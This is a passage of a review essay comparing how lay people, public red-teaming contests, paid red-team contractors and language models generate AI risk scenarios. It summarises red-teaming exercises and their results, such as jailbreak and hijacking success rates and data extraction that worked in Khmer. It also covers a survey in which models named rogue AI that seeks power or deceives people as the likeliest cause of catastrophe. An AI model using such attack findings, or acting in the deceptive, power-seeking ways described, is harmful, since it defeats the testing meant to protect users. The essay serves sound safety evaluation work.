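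Respondents rated some of the less common harms as more severe than the most common ones. In the misuse question, economic harms came up about twice as often as physical ones, but their average severity was 5.4 on an eight-point scale, compared with 6.7 for physical harms. Answers about stalled progress, such as slower work on climate change, were rare and had the highest average, at 7.5. An organiser who kept only the most frequent answers would have thrown out the answers about stalled progress.

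### Writing the whole scenario

Both surveys collected short answers, which leave out most of the path from cause to harm. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) asked people in the EU to write stories of about 300 words exploring how generative AI could harm the news environment five years in the future. The writers were news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers. Everyone received £11, and the best tenth of the stories earned another £2.

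The researchers collected 156 stories in August and September 2023. They removed 20 as off topic and another 17 that showed at least two signs of carelessness or machine writing, such as an implausibly quick finish. They then listed the specific impacts in the remaining 119 and recorded which groups mentioned each one.

| Writers | Stories | Impacts that only this group named |
|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Mental harm; changing job roles; loss of orientation; machine autonomy; copyright; superficial news; ethics; cybersecurity; media fatigue; a monopoly on opinion; loss of critical engagement |
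| Content creators | 41 | Blurring of journalism and advertising; lack of explainability; information chaos; public dissatisfaction |
| Technology developers | 43 | Loss of control; threats to free expression; lack of regulation; loss of journalistic integrity; hacking |

The full list has 50 impacts. All three groups named the same nine, including job losses, fake news and polarisation, while 20 others each came from only one group. News consumers supplied 11 of those 20, although they wrote the fewest stories and had the least professional knowledge of the subject. This appears to be very good evidence for inviting lay people.

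This evidence is weaker than it looks. An impact that appears in only one story will always seem exclusive to that writer's group, so chance could produce many of these entries. The entries also depend on how impacts are labeled. Developers get credit for "hacking" and news consumers for "cybersecurity", but a reader could reasonably merge the two.

Only news consumers raised copyright in their stories, though one would expect content creators to worry about it most. In one story, a character called Adam recognises his own drawing in an AI system's output. But when Kieslich and colleagues asked afterwards how to reduce the risks, some respondents, especially content creators, suggested copyright protection. If the researchers had relied on the stories alone, they might have concluded that content creators were unaware of a problem they in fact knew about.

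What each group emphasized is more informative than the list of exclusive impacts. News consumers wrote most about personal well-being and whether they could trust what they read. Content creators focused on the quality of journalism, and developers were the most likely to describe attacks on computer systems. Kieslich and colleagues attribute this to the writers' different roles. The instructions may have had a similar effect, because they told each group to choose a main character in its own role, and someone writing about a journalist will probably write about journalism.

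The background material could also have shaped the answers. All the writers first read an explanation of generative AI that listed problems with accuracy, attribution and bias as the technology's limitations. All three groups then named inaccuracy and bias. Nobody mentioned environmental costs, and Kieslich and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions directed attention to the media.

The stories did explain why people would let the harm happen, which lists of harms usually leave out. In several of them, news organisations under financial pressure publish AI-written articles without checking them. The articles contain errors, readers stop trusting the news, and society becomes more divided. One writer described a journalist who suspects his AI tool is unreliable and has to decide whether to use it anyway or spend longer on his own research. Kieslich and colleagues found that earlier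 expert frameworks for language and image models paid less attention to such dilemmas. Lay writers can evidently produce a connected threat scenario, at least about a field they encounter every day.

### Public red-teaming events

A red-teaming event lets people test a real system rather than rely on imagination. The best known took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anyone at the convention could take part, and Michigan Public (2023) interviewed a community college student who had come specifically for the contest. However, people who attend a hacker convention are not representative of the general public.

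The White House supported the event, and one of its science advisers called it the first public assessment of this kind (Mislove, 2023, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*). The format left little room to find the novel risks mentioned in the article's title. Contestants had 50 minutes to work on 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers had chosen the categories, which included political misinformation, demographic bias, cybersecurity breaches and claims that an AI system was sentient. A contestant could find a new way to make a chatbot give false information about an election, but had little reason to report a type of harm that wasn't on the list.

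The contestants made 2,702 submissions. They struggled to get the chatbots to break their own rules but easily got them to state falsehoods, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. The time limit may have affected this result. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises, including this one, and found that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on risks that were easy to trigger. More complicated risks may go untested. Many successful attacks in one category therefore don't show that it is the most dangerous.

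At the next DEF CON, in 2024, the organisers changed the task by giving participants a single model and asking for flaws that its model card didn't mention, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. This is a much better way to look for omissions, because participants succeed by finding something the model card leaves out. It also demands more of them. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2023 challenges as broadly accessible and the 2024 event as "less flashy and more procedural", with everyone using the same testing software. An organiser who asks for more careful reports may have to accept a narrower range of participants.

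Kennedy and colleagues describe another exercise from 2024, which was open to any adult living in the US and enrolled 457 people. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers then tested other products against six categories of risk at a security conference. They also had to judge how useful the list of risks was as a guide to testing, so, unusually, they could criticise the categories as well as look for failures that fit them. The organisers gave this opportunity only to people who had already done well at a task with fixed targets.

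The exercises of 2025 and 2026 mostly kept to fixed targets. The testing company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran the largest, which lasted a month in spring 2025. They specified 44 harmful behaviours in advance and offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked 22 models that could act as agents, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or about 3%, succeeded. In a later competition described by NIST, participants developed a single type of attack, hijacking, against 13 leading models.

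Singapore's two exercises show how much the findings depend on what participants are asked to look for. In late 2024 IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, asked participants to look for cultural stereotypes in four language models. They found many, and Campaign Asia reported that 86.1% of the cases of bias took only one prompt. In 2026 IMDA asked participants to look for data leaks instead, and they found those. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that simple requests were sometimes enough to extract protected information. Stereotypes had not disappeared by then, but IMDA was no longer asking participants to look for them.

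Both exercises also support the argument for local knowledge. Participants in 2026 came from 14 Asian countries and tested simulated applications in English and regional languages. Attempts to extract data from one application failed for over an hour in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. A developer whose testers all worked in English could easily have missed this weakness. But local knowledge doesn't always come from the general public. The first exercise combined more than 300 online participants with 54 specialists in linguistics, sociology and cultural studies who attended in person, so its findings can't all count as evidence for lay participation.

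Most of these events are open to the public but limit which failures entrants can look for. A contest with 44 set targets is therefore more like contract work than a survey. Thousands of participants can discover how easily a listed failure occurs, and in which languages, but they add few new failure modes unless the organisers reward them for looking beyond the list.

### Do people repeat the news?

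Sceptics can object that public exercises are an expensive way to collect concerns the news already covers. Some evidence supports this. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that all three groups wrote about disinformation and job losses because both are prominent in public debate. Li and colleagues asked respondents for their general opinions about the impact of generative AI before showing them any story. Job losses came up in 12.8% of the explanations, environmental harm in 11.6%, and the loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4%, all of which are familiar from the news.

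The survey question's wording may explain the environmental figure, which otherwise looks like the clearest example of media influence. Hardly anyone in Mun and colleagues' earlier survey had mentioned the environment, and Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may since have made people more aware of it. But Li and colleagues asked about AI's impact "on you, people around you, society, and the environment", so respondents may have mentioned the environment because the question did. The effects of the news and the wording can't be separated using this figure.

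Respondents' answers resembled news coverage less once they had a particular task to think about. Failures in how people use AI, including malicious use, are the most common type in public incident records, which draw heavily on the press. Respondents should have named these failures often if they were repeating the news, but they mostly complained about wrong or disappointing answers. The press often covers hallucination but seldom covers overly wordy chatbots, and respondents often explained their answers by describing things that had happened to them.

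News may have more influence on which failures people find believable. Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may explain why respondents rated failures caused by users as most likely. This is a conjecture, because none of the three studies compared respondents' answers with the news they had followed. Researchers could test it by recording what people read and watch, then checking whether those who follow AI news name different failures from those who don't.

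The objection may be partly right, but it also applies to experts, who read one another's papers and borrow one another's categories. It has much less force against answers that draw on someone's own circumstances, such as that of the respondent who used AI for recipes but wouldn't trust it to cook for a friend with an allergy.

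## The case for paid red-team contractors

Paid red-teamers, like the contestants at public events, can test a real system instead of guessing what it would do. Systems sometimes behave in ways that neither designers nor users had thought of, and someone who spends hours provoking one may be the first to notice. But the client decides what the testers try to provoke, how long they have and who reads the results.

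### From the client's list to the client's summary

Two papers clearly document red-teaming exercises from start to finish, though the chatbots tested are long obsolete. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its early chatbots. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2024) describes a more tightly controlled exercise at Google DeepMind.

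The client normally starts with a list of harms. Google DeepMind took its list from a content policy, a set of rules about what a chatbot must not produce. In a Microsoft Research essay, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) observe that companies rarely explain how they decide what counts as harmful. They also note that the usual categories, such as hate speech, graphic violence and self-harm, closely resemble those of social media moderation.

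Someone then turns the list into a written brief. Anthropic's brief was short and didn't define "harmful". It gave the crowdworkers a few example topics and asked them to be creative and stick to one topic per conversation. At Google DeepMind, software assembled a new brief for each conversation from up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. For example, a tester might have to pose as someone looking up facts and get the chatbot to stereotype Black women.

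Anthropic recruited 324 people in the US, nearly all of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. It paid them $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, which came to at least California's minimum wage of $15 an hour. Google DeepMind paid its 225 testers for their time, so that they had no reason to rush. It also set a quota that half the attacks on each demographic group should come from members of that group. It couldn't recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so the attacks on those groups fell short of the quota.

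Most conversations in Anthropic's exercise lasted one to four turns, while Google DeepMind's testers averaged 16 turns per conversation. At each turn, Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

Other people then label the results. Anthropic sent 1,000 of the conversations to three reviewers each, who rated the attack and chose up to two of 20 topic labels. The reviewers and the original attackers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. Their agreement score was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Google DeepMind asked two raters to explain their verdicts and brought in a third when the two were far apart. Google DeepMind also found that when a conversation targeted a demographic group, raters from that group judged that the chatbot had broken the rule 45% of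 the time, compared with 39% for other raters.

A surprising finding can easily get lost in the last stage, the summary. Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks and charted about 3% of them by topic, using the 20 labels. "Other" was one of the common labels, so someone who saw only the chart would learn that testers had found attacks outside the listed topics, but not what they were.

### Who does the testing, and in what conditions

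Anthropic's crowdworkers differed from the general population, at least judging by the 115 who answered a demographic survey. The table compares them with everyone who worked on Google DeepMind's exercise, including the raters.

| | Anthropic, 2022 (115 people) | Google DeepMind, 2024 (313 people) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 81.7% | 55.3% |
| Black or African American | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.9% | 12.8% |
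| Asian | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Women | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0% | 14.4% |
| No disability | 92% | 45.7% |

Only one respondent in the first column was Hispanic, which is strikingly low for a US workforce. *LaMDA* (2022), Google's paper on an earlier chatbot, also warns that its crowdworkers may not reflect its users. The figures are old, though, and the second column shows that a client who tries can recruit a more varied group. Anthropic also collected the survey anonymously and couldn't match people to their attacks, so it is unclear how much the makeup of the first group affected the findings.

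The number of active testers may matter more. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced about 80% of the attacks, so most of the attacks came from far fewer people's ideas than the total number of workers would suggest. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a group, changing the group and the word's first letter each time. Ganguli and colleagues blame the payment system, which rewarded people for finishing conversations quickly.

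Testing can also be unpleasant. Gillespie and colleagues warn that spending the day pretending to be a racist or a trafficker might cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. They add that companies are increasingly moving the work to outside vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections. In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 people who set such tasks, and three representatives of crowdwork platforms. The workers wanted specific warnings about disturbing material, but some of the people setting the tasks feared that detailed warnings would put workers off.

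Working conditions vary. Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly said they enjoyed the task. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, and heard about exhaustion and employers who offered no psychological support. One interviewee said that men had complained about the effects of reviewing AI-generated pornography, and that managers gradually gave all of that work to women.

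Protecting testers may leave some harms less thoroughly tested. Anthropic seems right to have encouraged its crowdworkers to choose topics they could tolerate, but self-harm and child abuse were among the less common labels in the results. Nobody checked whether that encouragement was the cause. A client who lets testers avoid the worst material should probably pay someone with training and support to cover it.

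### Specialists hired for one domain

Specialists usually work under fewer constraints than crowdsourced testers. The 2024 review of six red-teaming exercises by Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Expert teams had looser time limits, and in two cases testing continued for six or seven months before release. Some experts also received versions of the model without its safety guardrails.

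Experts are most obviously useful for judging answers. A crowdworker who persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a drug may not know whether the instructions would work, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know which of their crowdworkers could tell. A specialist may also think of requests that others wouldn't. Anthropic's chatbot was trained partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attack that asked it to write a harmful program. The crowdworkers' instructions allowed such requests but didn't mention them. The researchers suggest that including more domain experts might have led to such attacks, or that a hint in the instructions might have been enough.

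Clients still have to decide which specialists to hire. OpenAI had more than 50 experts test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, but Gillespie and colleagues note that they came mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the teams that police online platforms. A specialist who knows a subject well can also misjudge how people will use a chatbot. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that it used standard psychological questionnaires. These were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot sent them.

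### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Fixed tests can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a person talking to a system can follow up on anything odd. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. This is the best support for the idea that testing a real system turns up failures nobody had listed.

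The result is weaker evidence about contractors than it seems. One of the six exercises was the public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and another used language models as the attackers. The review also relied on what organisations had chosen to publish, and they have little reason to publicise an exercise that found nothing.

One small example comes from Anthropic's exercise, where paid crowdworkers tried to get personal information out of the chatbot in 916 of the attacks. When Anthropic's staff checked the addresses it gave, some appeared to be invented. Someone listing threats in advance might have predicted only that a chatbot would leak real addresses. An invented address can also send a stranger to somebody's door, but preventing it requires a different fix.

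Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of testing real products. It describes more than 80 operations by the company's own red team, which consults outside specialists when it can't judge an answer itself. The team starts from the damage a product could do and works backwards, because the same model poses different risks when summarising patient records than when helping with creative writing.

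Several of the cases Bullwinkel and colleagues describe involve no attacker. In one, the team posed as users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who talked about self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying gender, and counted by hand the genders it drew in each role. They argue that most AI safety research assumes hostile intent and overlooks the ways a system can fail an ordinary user.

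These cases mostly show people testing an idea they already had. For instance, when newer models seemed likely to be more persuasive, the team wondered whether a scammer could use one, then turned the idea into a concrete scenario by building a demonstration that showed it was possible. The team also belonged to Microsoft and had a say in defining new categories of harm. A contractor with a fixed brief may have the same access to a system but much less freedom to investigate anything that looks strange.

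### How the brief limits the findings

Some briefs leave testers almost nothing to discover. Ren and colleagues interviewed an outside expert who tested a government chatbot in China. The expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Another interviewee worked for a social media company where each team member monitored a set of keywords and the team discussed nothing else. A harmful answer that avoided the listed words could pass such a test. The study had only 17 interviewees, two of whom worked for outside red-teaming firms, so it can't show how common these briefs are.

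Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of conversations from their own red-team exercise and Anthropic's with conversations that real users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. Software sorted the conversations into 20 groups by similarity, and reviewers named each group. The table gives the share of each sample in six of the groups.

| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Google DeepMind's testers | Flagged by users |
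|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 14.2% | 3.9% |

Google DeepMind's brief clearly steered its testers. The two groups of conversations about bias and racism make up about 42% of their total, compared with about 6% for Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had an open brief. Weidinger and colleagues argue that an open brief doesn't give wider coverage, because testers still cluster around certain harms, which the client hasn't chosen. This is a fair defence of tight briefs, since a client who names the harms at least knows what the testers were not looking for.

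Both sets of testers rarely asked for ordinary advice, although such requests account for nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged. Measured against those conversations, the over-generation ratio for advice is about 0.02 for Anthropic's crowdworkers and 0.04 for Google DeepMind's testers. The second figure is surprising because Google DeepMind's testers had instructions to imitate everyday uses. Being asked to make a chatbot break a rule may discourage people from asking it for everyday advice, such as where to go on holiday.

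The row on malicious acts needs more caution. It implies that Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote about fifty times too many requests for help with such acts, but criminals who get useful help from a chatbot are unlikely to report it. Users flag what bothers them, including failures that do little harm. The image row is also poor evidence of which failures people could imagine, since Google DeepMind's testers couldn't upload files and many real users could.

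In a 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues tested how much the instructions given to a red-teamer affect the results. They rewrote five real sets of instructions, including Anthropic's, into 45 versions and used each to direct the same AI attacker, for 22,500 attacks in all. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack, which changed them by about 1.31. The experiment didn't involve human testers, and contractors might respond differently to the same wording. The researchers also counted successful attacks without checking whether any revealed a new kind of failure.

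Even when testers are unrestricted, their findings can be lost because the client doesn't want to hear them. Both of the outsourced testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed described pressure to let the defending team win. One was on a team that tested weather-prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors supplying the AI system. Furious managers eventually ordered the team to stop its attacks. Such reactions are more likely when testing starts late, because fixing a serious flaw then means expensive rework. Most interviewees said that testing began only after developers had built the software.

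None of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' 2024 review led a company to withhold its model. Developers may have fixed the problems rather than suppressed the findings, but outsiders often couldn't tell whether they had fixed them. Feffer and colleagues suspect that internal teams may never recommend blocking a release, and that external teams might but often lack the power to block one. Contractors may also be unable to go public. Gillespie and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements have historically kept content moderators from speaking about their working conditions, and can prevent red-teamers from raising concerns too.

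### Slow harms, other people and other languages

None of these studies counted how often contractors name harms that build up slowly, fall on people outside the conversation or appear in languages other than English. Any conclusion about how well contractors cover these harms is therefore inferred from how clients organise the work.

Contractors very probably write too few scenarios about slow harms. A tester with 50 minutes and a rule to break won't see someone become dependent on a chatbot over several months. The categories borrowed from social media moderation don't help, since moderators mostly judge one post at a time. One of the outsourced testers in China did describe a lasting harm, which was that older people who received a false weather or disaster alert from an AI system were unlikely to trust the technology again. But he learned this from a survey of users, and attacking the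 system wouldn't have revealed it. Role-play like Microsoft's can cover one bad conversation with a distressed person, but it can't show the cumulative effect of a hundred mildly bad ones.

Contractors seem good at finding harms to people other than the user when the evidence is in the chatbot's words. Discrimination and hate speech, which can both hurt people who never use the chatbot, were the two most common labels in Anthropic's exercise. Contractors are probably much worse at finding harms that leave no trace in a transcript, such as the effect on a job applicant when an employer relies on a chatbot's polite but mistaken summary of their CV.

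Anthropic and Google DeepMind recruited testers only in the US, and Google DeepMind's worked only in English. Microsoft's team tested one family of models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Developers had done the later stages of training only in English, but the models' safe behaviour carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Those three are widely used, however, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less common languages need further study. Participants in Singapore's public exercise found a weakness in Khmer, which suggests that they are right. Contractors working for American companies have therefore probably produced too few examples of failures in other languages, but a client can fix this by hiring people who speak them.

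Finding slow harms would require a different kind of contract. Feffer and colleagues noted in 2024 that none of the six exercises they examined had given a crowdsourced team both an open brief and generous resources. A client could hire such a team to use a chatbot every day for several months and report anything that worried them. If the team still missed slow harms, the brief would be a less likely cause.

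## The case for language models

Paying people to use a chatbot every day for months is expensive, so human searches for failures tend to stop early. Language models can keep searching very cheaply. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked language models a question about AI risk 3,330 times for about $35.

The price matters because without a model's list, developers would often have no list. Many never filled in the risk template in their model cards. A small developer who would never hire a red team could at least ask a model for a first draft.

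Language models have also learned from text on many subjects, while a human expert such as a virologist may know little about power grids or employment law. So the best argument for using models is that they can search for threat scenarios more widely and quickly than any affordable team of people, even if much of what they produce is wrong or obvious.

### How people prompt for scenarios

The simplest method is a direct prompt. The firm behind the recipe chatbot could ask a model to list the ways its product might hurt someone and get an answer in seconds. It could also first give the model a persona, such as an allergy nurse, who might raise cross-contamination, or a lawyer, who might raise liability. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, describe 4Strat, a commercial platform that offers both personas and an AI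 risk generator and whose users include the European Commission.

Both methods leave the model free to skip people or problems. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) reduces that freedom with a grid. The tool first prompts GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to list everyone an AI system might affect. Each of these stakeholders gets a row, and each column is a way the system could misbehave, such as a false alarm or a missed case. For every cell, the tool writes the opening of a short story that puts the reader in the stakeholder's place and breaks off at "you may be harmed because". A person or a model then finishes the sentence.

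Respondents in Li and colleagues' survey seldom thought of harm to strangers, and the grid could help fill that gap. It would have a separate row for the stranger whose phone number the chatbot gives out, provided that someone or something had listed him.

Later tools vary the method. *Farsight* (2024) moves from possible uses to stakeholders to harms, and lets the developer edit the results at each stage. According to *RiskLens* (2026), *Farsight* also retrieves reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt. *ECHO* (2025) crosses stakeholders with types of bias, but then asks people and models to pick harms from a fixed list, so it can't find harms missing from the list.

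Assisted hazard analysis is the most demanding method. Engineers have long used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to study aircraft and medical devices. They list everything that controls the system and every action each controller can take. For each action, they ask what happens if it is missing, happens when it shouldn't, happens at the wrong time, or lasts too long or not long enough. For example, the recipe chatbot's nut warning could be missing, appear on so many safe recipes that cooks ignore it, or arrive after the meal is in the oven.

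The work is tedious, which makes it attractive to automate. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which software creates a blank for every combination of controller, action and type of error. A language model must fill each blank with a hazard or explain why none applies. This makes it hard to overlook a combination, but the model still writes the list of controllers and actions freely, and the software creates no blanks for a controller missing from that list.

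A good form doesn't make up for a weak model. Tetteh and colleagues had two pairs of models analyse the tool itself and searched the results for 29 safety principles. The stronger pair recovered 26 of them and the weaker pair 15. The search looked for particular wording, so it may have missed principles that a model phrased unusually.

### Many scenarios, and someone to read them

The harms that GPT-3 wrote for the AHA! grid were mostly usable. Buçinca and colleagues applied the grid to five imagined systems, which screened job applicants, assessed loans, moderated online posts, monitored workplace messages and diagnosed disease. GPT-3 and 98 crowdworkers completed the same stories, producing 4,113 examples. Only 7% of the examples made no sense or described no actual harm. Crowdworkers wrote 63% of those, even though the researchers had already rejected and replaced about 40% of the crowdworkers'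 answers for reasons such as gibberish or impossible speed.

GPT-3 and the paid crowdworkers also named a similar variety of harms. For each stakeholder in the job-screening example, the crowdworkers covered 11.1 types of harm on average and GPT-3 covered 10.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the five examples. The researchers helped GPT-3 by showing it a few harms they had written themselves, but it is also a very old model by the standards of late 2026.

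Using a language model to generate scenarios leaves people with a lot to review. Buçinca and colleagues showed the harms their tool generated to nine responsible-AI professionals, who believed they wouldn't have thought of some of them. But the interviewees also suggested that the tool shifts the problem from having ideas to reviewing them. Reviewers may not agree on what to keep. In *Farsight*'s data, three people rated the risk that an error in an AI-rewritten email would hurt those affected by a decision. One gave it the lowest possible score for both likelihood and severity, and another gave it the highest for both.

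### Valid risks missing from the answer key

*Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim that models find risks people miss, using records from an Italian security company. Each test item was a short excerpt from an interview about a client's computer systems. One described login software that in-house programmers had written and nobody had tested before release. The task was to name the threats and weaknesses, or say there were none. The company's finished analyses served as the answer key, but three senior reviewers could add to it when an answer named a genuine risk that the key lacked.

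The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their own and with access to relevant laws and standards. They also tested GPT-3.5 after further training on the company's past analyses.

| | Accuracy | Share of reported risks that were real | Share of real risks found | Scenarios in which it added a valid risk to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 86% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| Models as sold | 57% | 51% | 89% | 18% |
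| Models with reference documents | 51% | 48% | 96% | 52% |
| Model with further training | 83% | 83% | 98% | 0% |

The people were more accurate but never added anything to the key, while models with reference documents added to it in about half of the scenarios. The models averaged about 14 minutes for an analysis that took a person about three hours, although a reviewer then needed nearly 40 minutes to check each analysis.

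Part of the models' success came from reporting risks so often. GPT-3.5 with reference documents added a valid risk in 67% of scenarios, more than any other version. It missed no real risks, and its accuracy equalled the share of its reported risks that were real, which is only possible if it never correctly called a scenario safe. A source that always reports a risk will sometimes be right about one that everyone else missed, but whether it is worth using depends on how much trouble false alarms cause.

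The version with further training came close to the human experts in accuracy but added nothing new. Its training analyses came from the same company as the answer key, so it probably learned to leave out whatever the company usually left out. An organisation that trains a language model on its own past threat models may get fast, accurate results that miss the same threats it has missed before.

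There are good reasons not to conclude that models in general identify more risks than experts. Only two people did the human analyses, a junior system administrator with three years' experience and a cipher operator with five years' experience and a background in logistics. The reviewers, who had between 15 and 45 years' experience, recognised the added risks as valid and might have named some of them unprompted. The models date from late 2023 and early 2024. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is less clear whether they would still add as many risks. The test also concerned computer security, where a national authority had already classified the threats, but there is no such settled list for AI failures.

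### What models name when the answer is open

Few of these results show which AI failures models tend to describe. AHA! comes closest, because GPT-3 completed each story in its own words. GPT-3 gave more examples than the crowdworkers did of systems working badly for some people, of people unfairly losing jobs, money or services, and of damage to well-being. The crowdworkers gave more examples of stereotyping and of legal or reputational trouble. The difference in the mix of harms was clear in four of the five scenarios and marginal in the fifth, job screening.

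Buçinca and colleagues also varied whether an error happened once or repeatedly, which should have drawn out slow harms. The variation made no significant difference to the kinds of harm that people and GPT-3 named. The researchers say the wording may have changed too little, since in one case "a post" only became "posts". Anyone who wants a model to write about slow harms should probably describe months of use in the prompt rather than rely on a plural.

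Models may also stop too early on the path from cause to harm. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, asked five models to sort threats to 5G phone networks into six standard categories. Nearly every answer classed eavesdropping on one connection only as a leak of information, but according to the published standard, the eavesdropper may go on to impersonate someone or tamper with data. This was a sorting exercise with only six threats, and the models are well over a year old. But threat scenarios depend on how one step leads to another, so a writer who uses a model would be wise to keep asking what happens next.

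Weak documentation is another likely source of gaps. The tool in *LITMUS* (2026) breaks a planned use of a language model into small tasks, pairs each task with risks from a taxonomy, and searches the scientific literature for evidence that the risk applies. It worked well for thoroughly documented risks but poorly for those that researchers had seldom written about. A method that relies on existing papers will be weakest on new failures.

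People increasingly use models to write AI risk scenarios but have little evidence about which model to choose, according to Arisa Morozumi and Hisashi Hayashi. Their *From Output to Process* (*Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support*, 2025) is a case study of how models reason when they write such scenarios. A single case study can't establish which failures models over-generate across AI as a whole. Measuring that would require asking many models for free lists covering many real systems and sorting the answers with one taxonomy, as Rao and colleagues did for their material. Comparing the lists with actual incidents would also require ruling out memory, because a model trained on news reports of the incidents can reproduce them without foresight.

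### Why AI would destroy humanity, according to 241 models

Kauk tested far more models but asked a much narrower question. In November 2026 he asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a range and a short explanation, and chose the most likely main cause from four options. Kauk shuffled the options for every query and ran each query five times.

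| Cause offered | Examples in the prompt | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control ("rogue AI") | Pursuing flawed goals to extremes, seeking power, deceiving people | 88% |
| Competitive pressure ("AI race") | Automated warfare, companies putting profit before safety, growing dependence on AI | 10% |
| Organisational failure | Accidents, leaked or stolen systems, suppressed warnings | 1% |
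| Malicious use | Bioterrorism, propaganda, surveillance | About 0% |

Of the 241 models, 221 answered loss of control in most of their runs. Organisational failure and malicious use were rare answers whether the developer was American, Chinese or from elsewhere. The models also agreed on the probability more closely than researchers did. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers who answered the same question in 2023 had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% answered between 0% and 70%.

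Kauk's study doesn't show that models would write scenarios in the same proportions. The models chose one cause from four options and wrote no scenarios. A model that rated loss of control just slightly above bioterrorism could choose loss of control every time, yet still mention bioterrorism if asked for a list. If models did write scenarios in the same proportions, a company that relied on them would have plenty of stories about rogue AI and almost none about terrorists.

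The severity of the outcome matters too. A terrorist with an engineered virus might kill millions without ending humanity or permanently disempowering it, so someone who worried mostly about terrorism could still choose loss of control here. In the AI Risk Repository, AI systems that pursue their own goals make up 7% of risks, but comparing that figure with the 88% would be misleading because the repository covers risks of every severity, from rude chatbots to extinction.

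The boundaries between the options also affect the result. Gradual disempowerment seems to belong under competitive pressure, since the prompt included companies automating labour and a possible dependence on AI. A scenario in which people lose control of their future would then fall outside the "loss of control" category. Kauk used one prompt in English, so it is unclear how much the shares would change with different wording or another language.

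Most importantly, the study has no matching human figures, because the 2023 survey data that Kauk used for comparison cover researchers' probabilities, not their choice among these four causes. The models' answers would match the usual expert view if 88% of researchers also chose loss of control, but would overstate it if only 40% did. The study shows that models resemble one another in their choice of cause, but not that they differ from people.

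### Simulated experts and real ones

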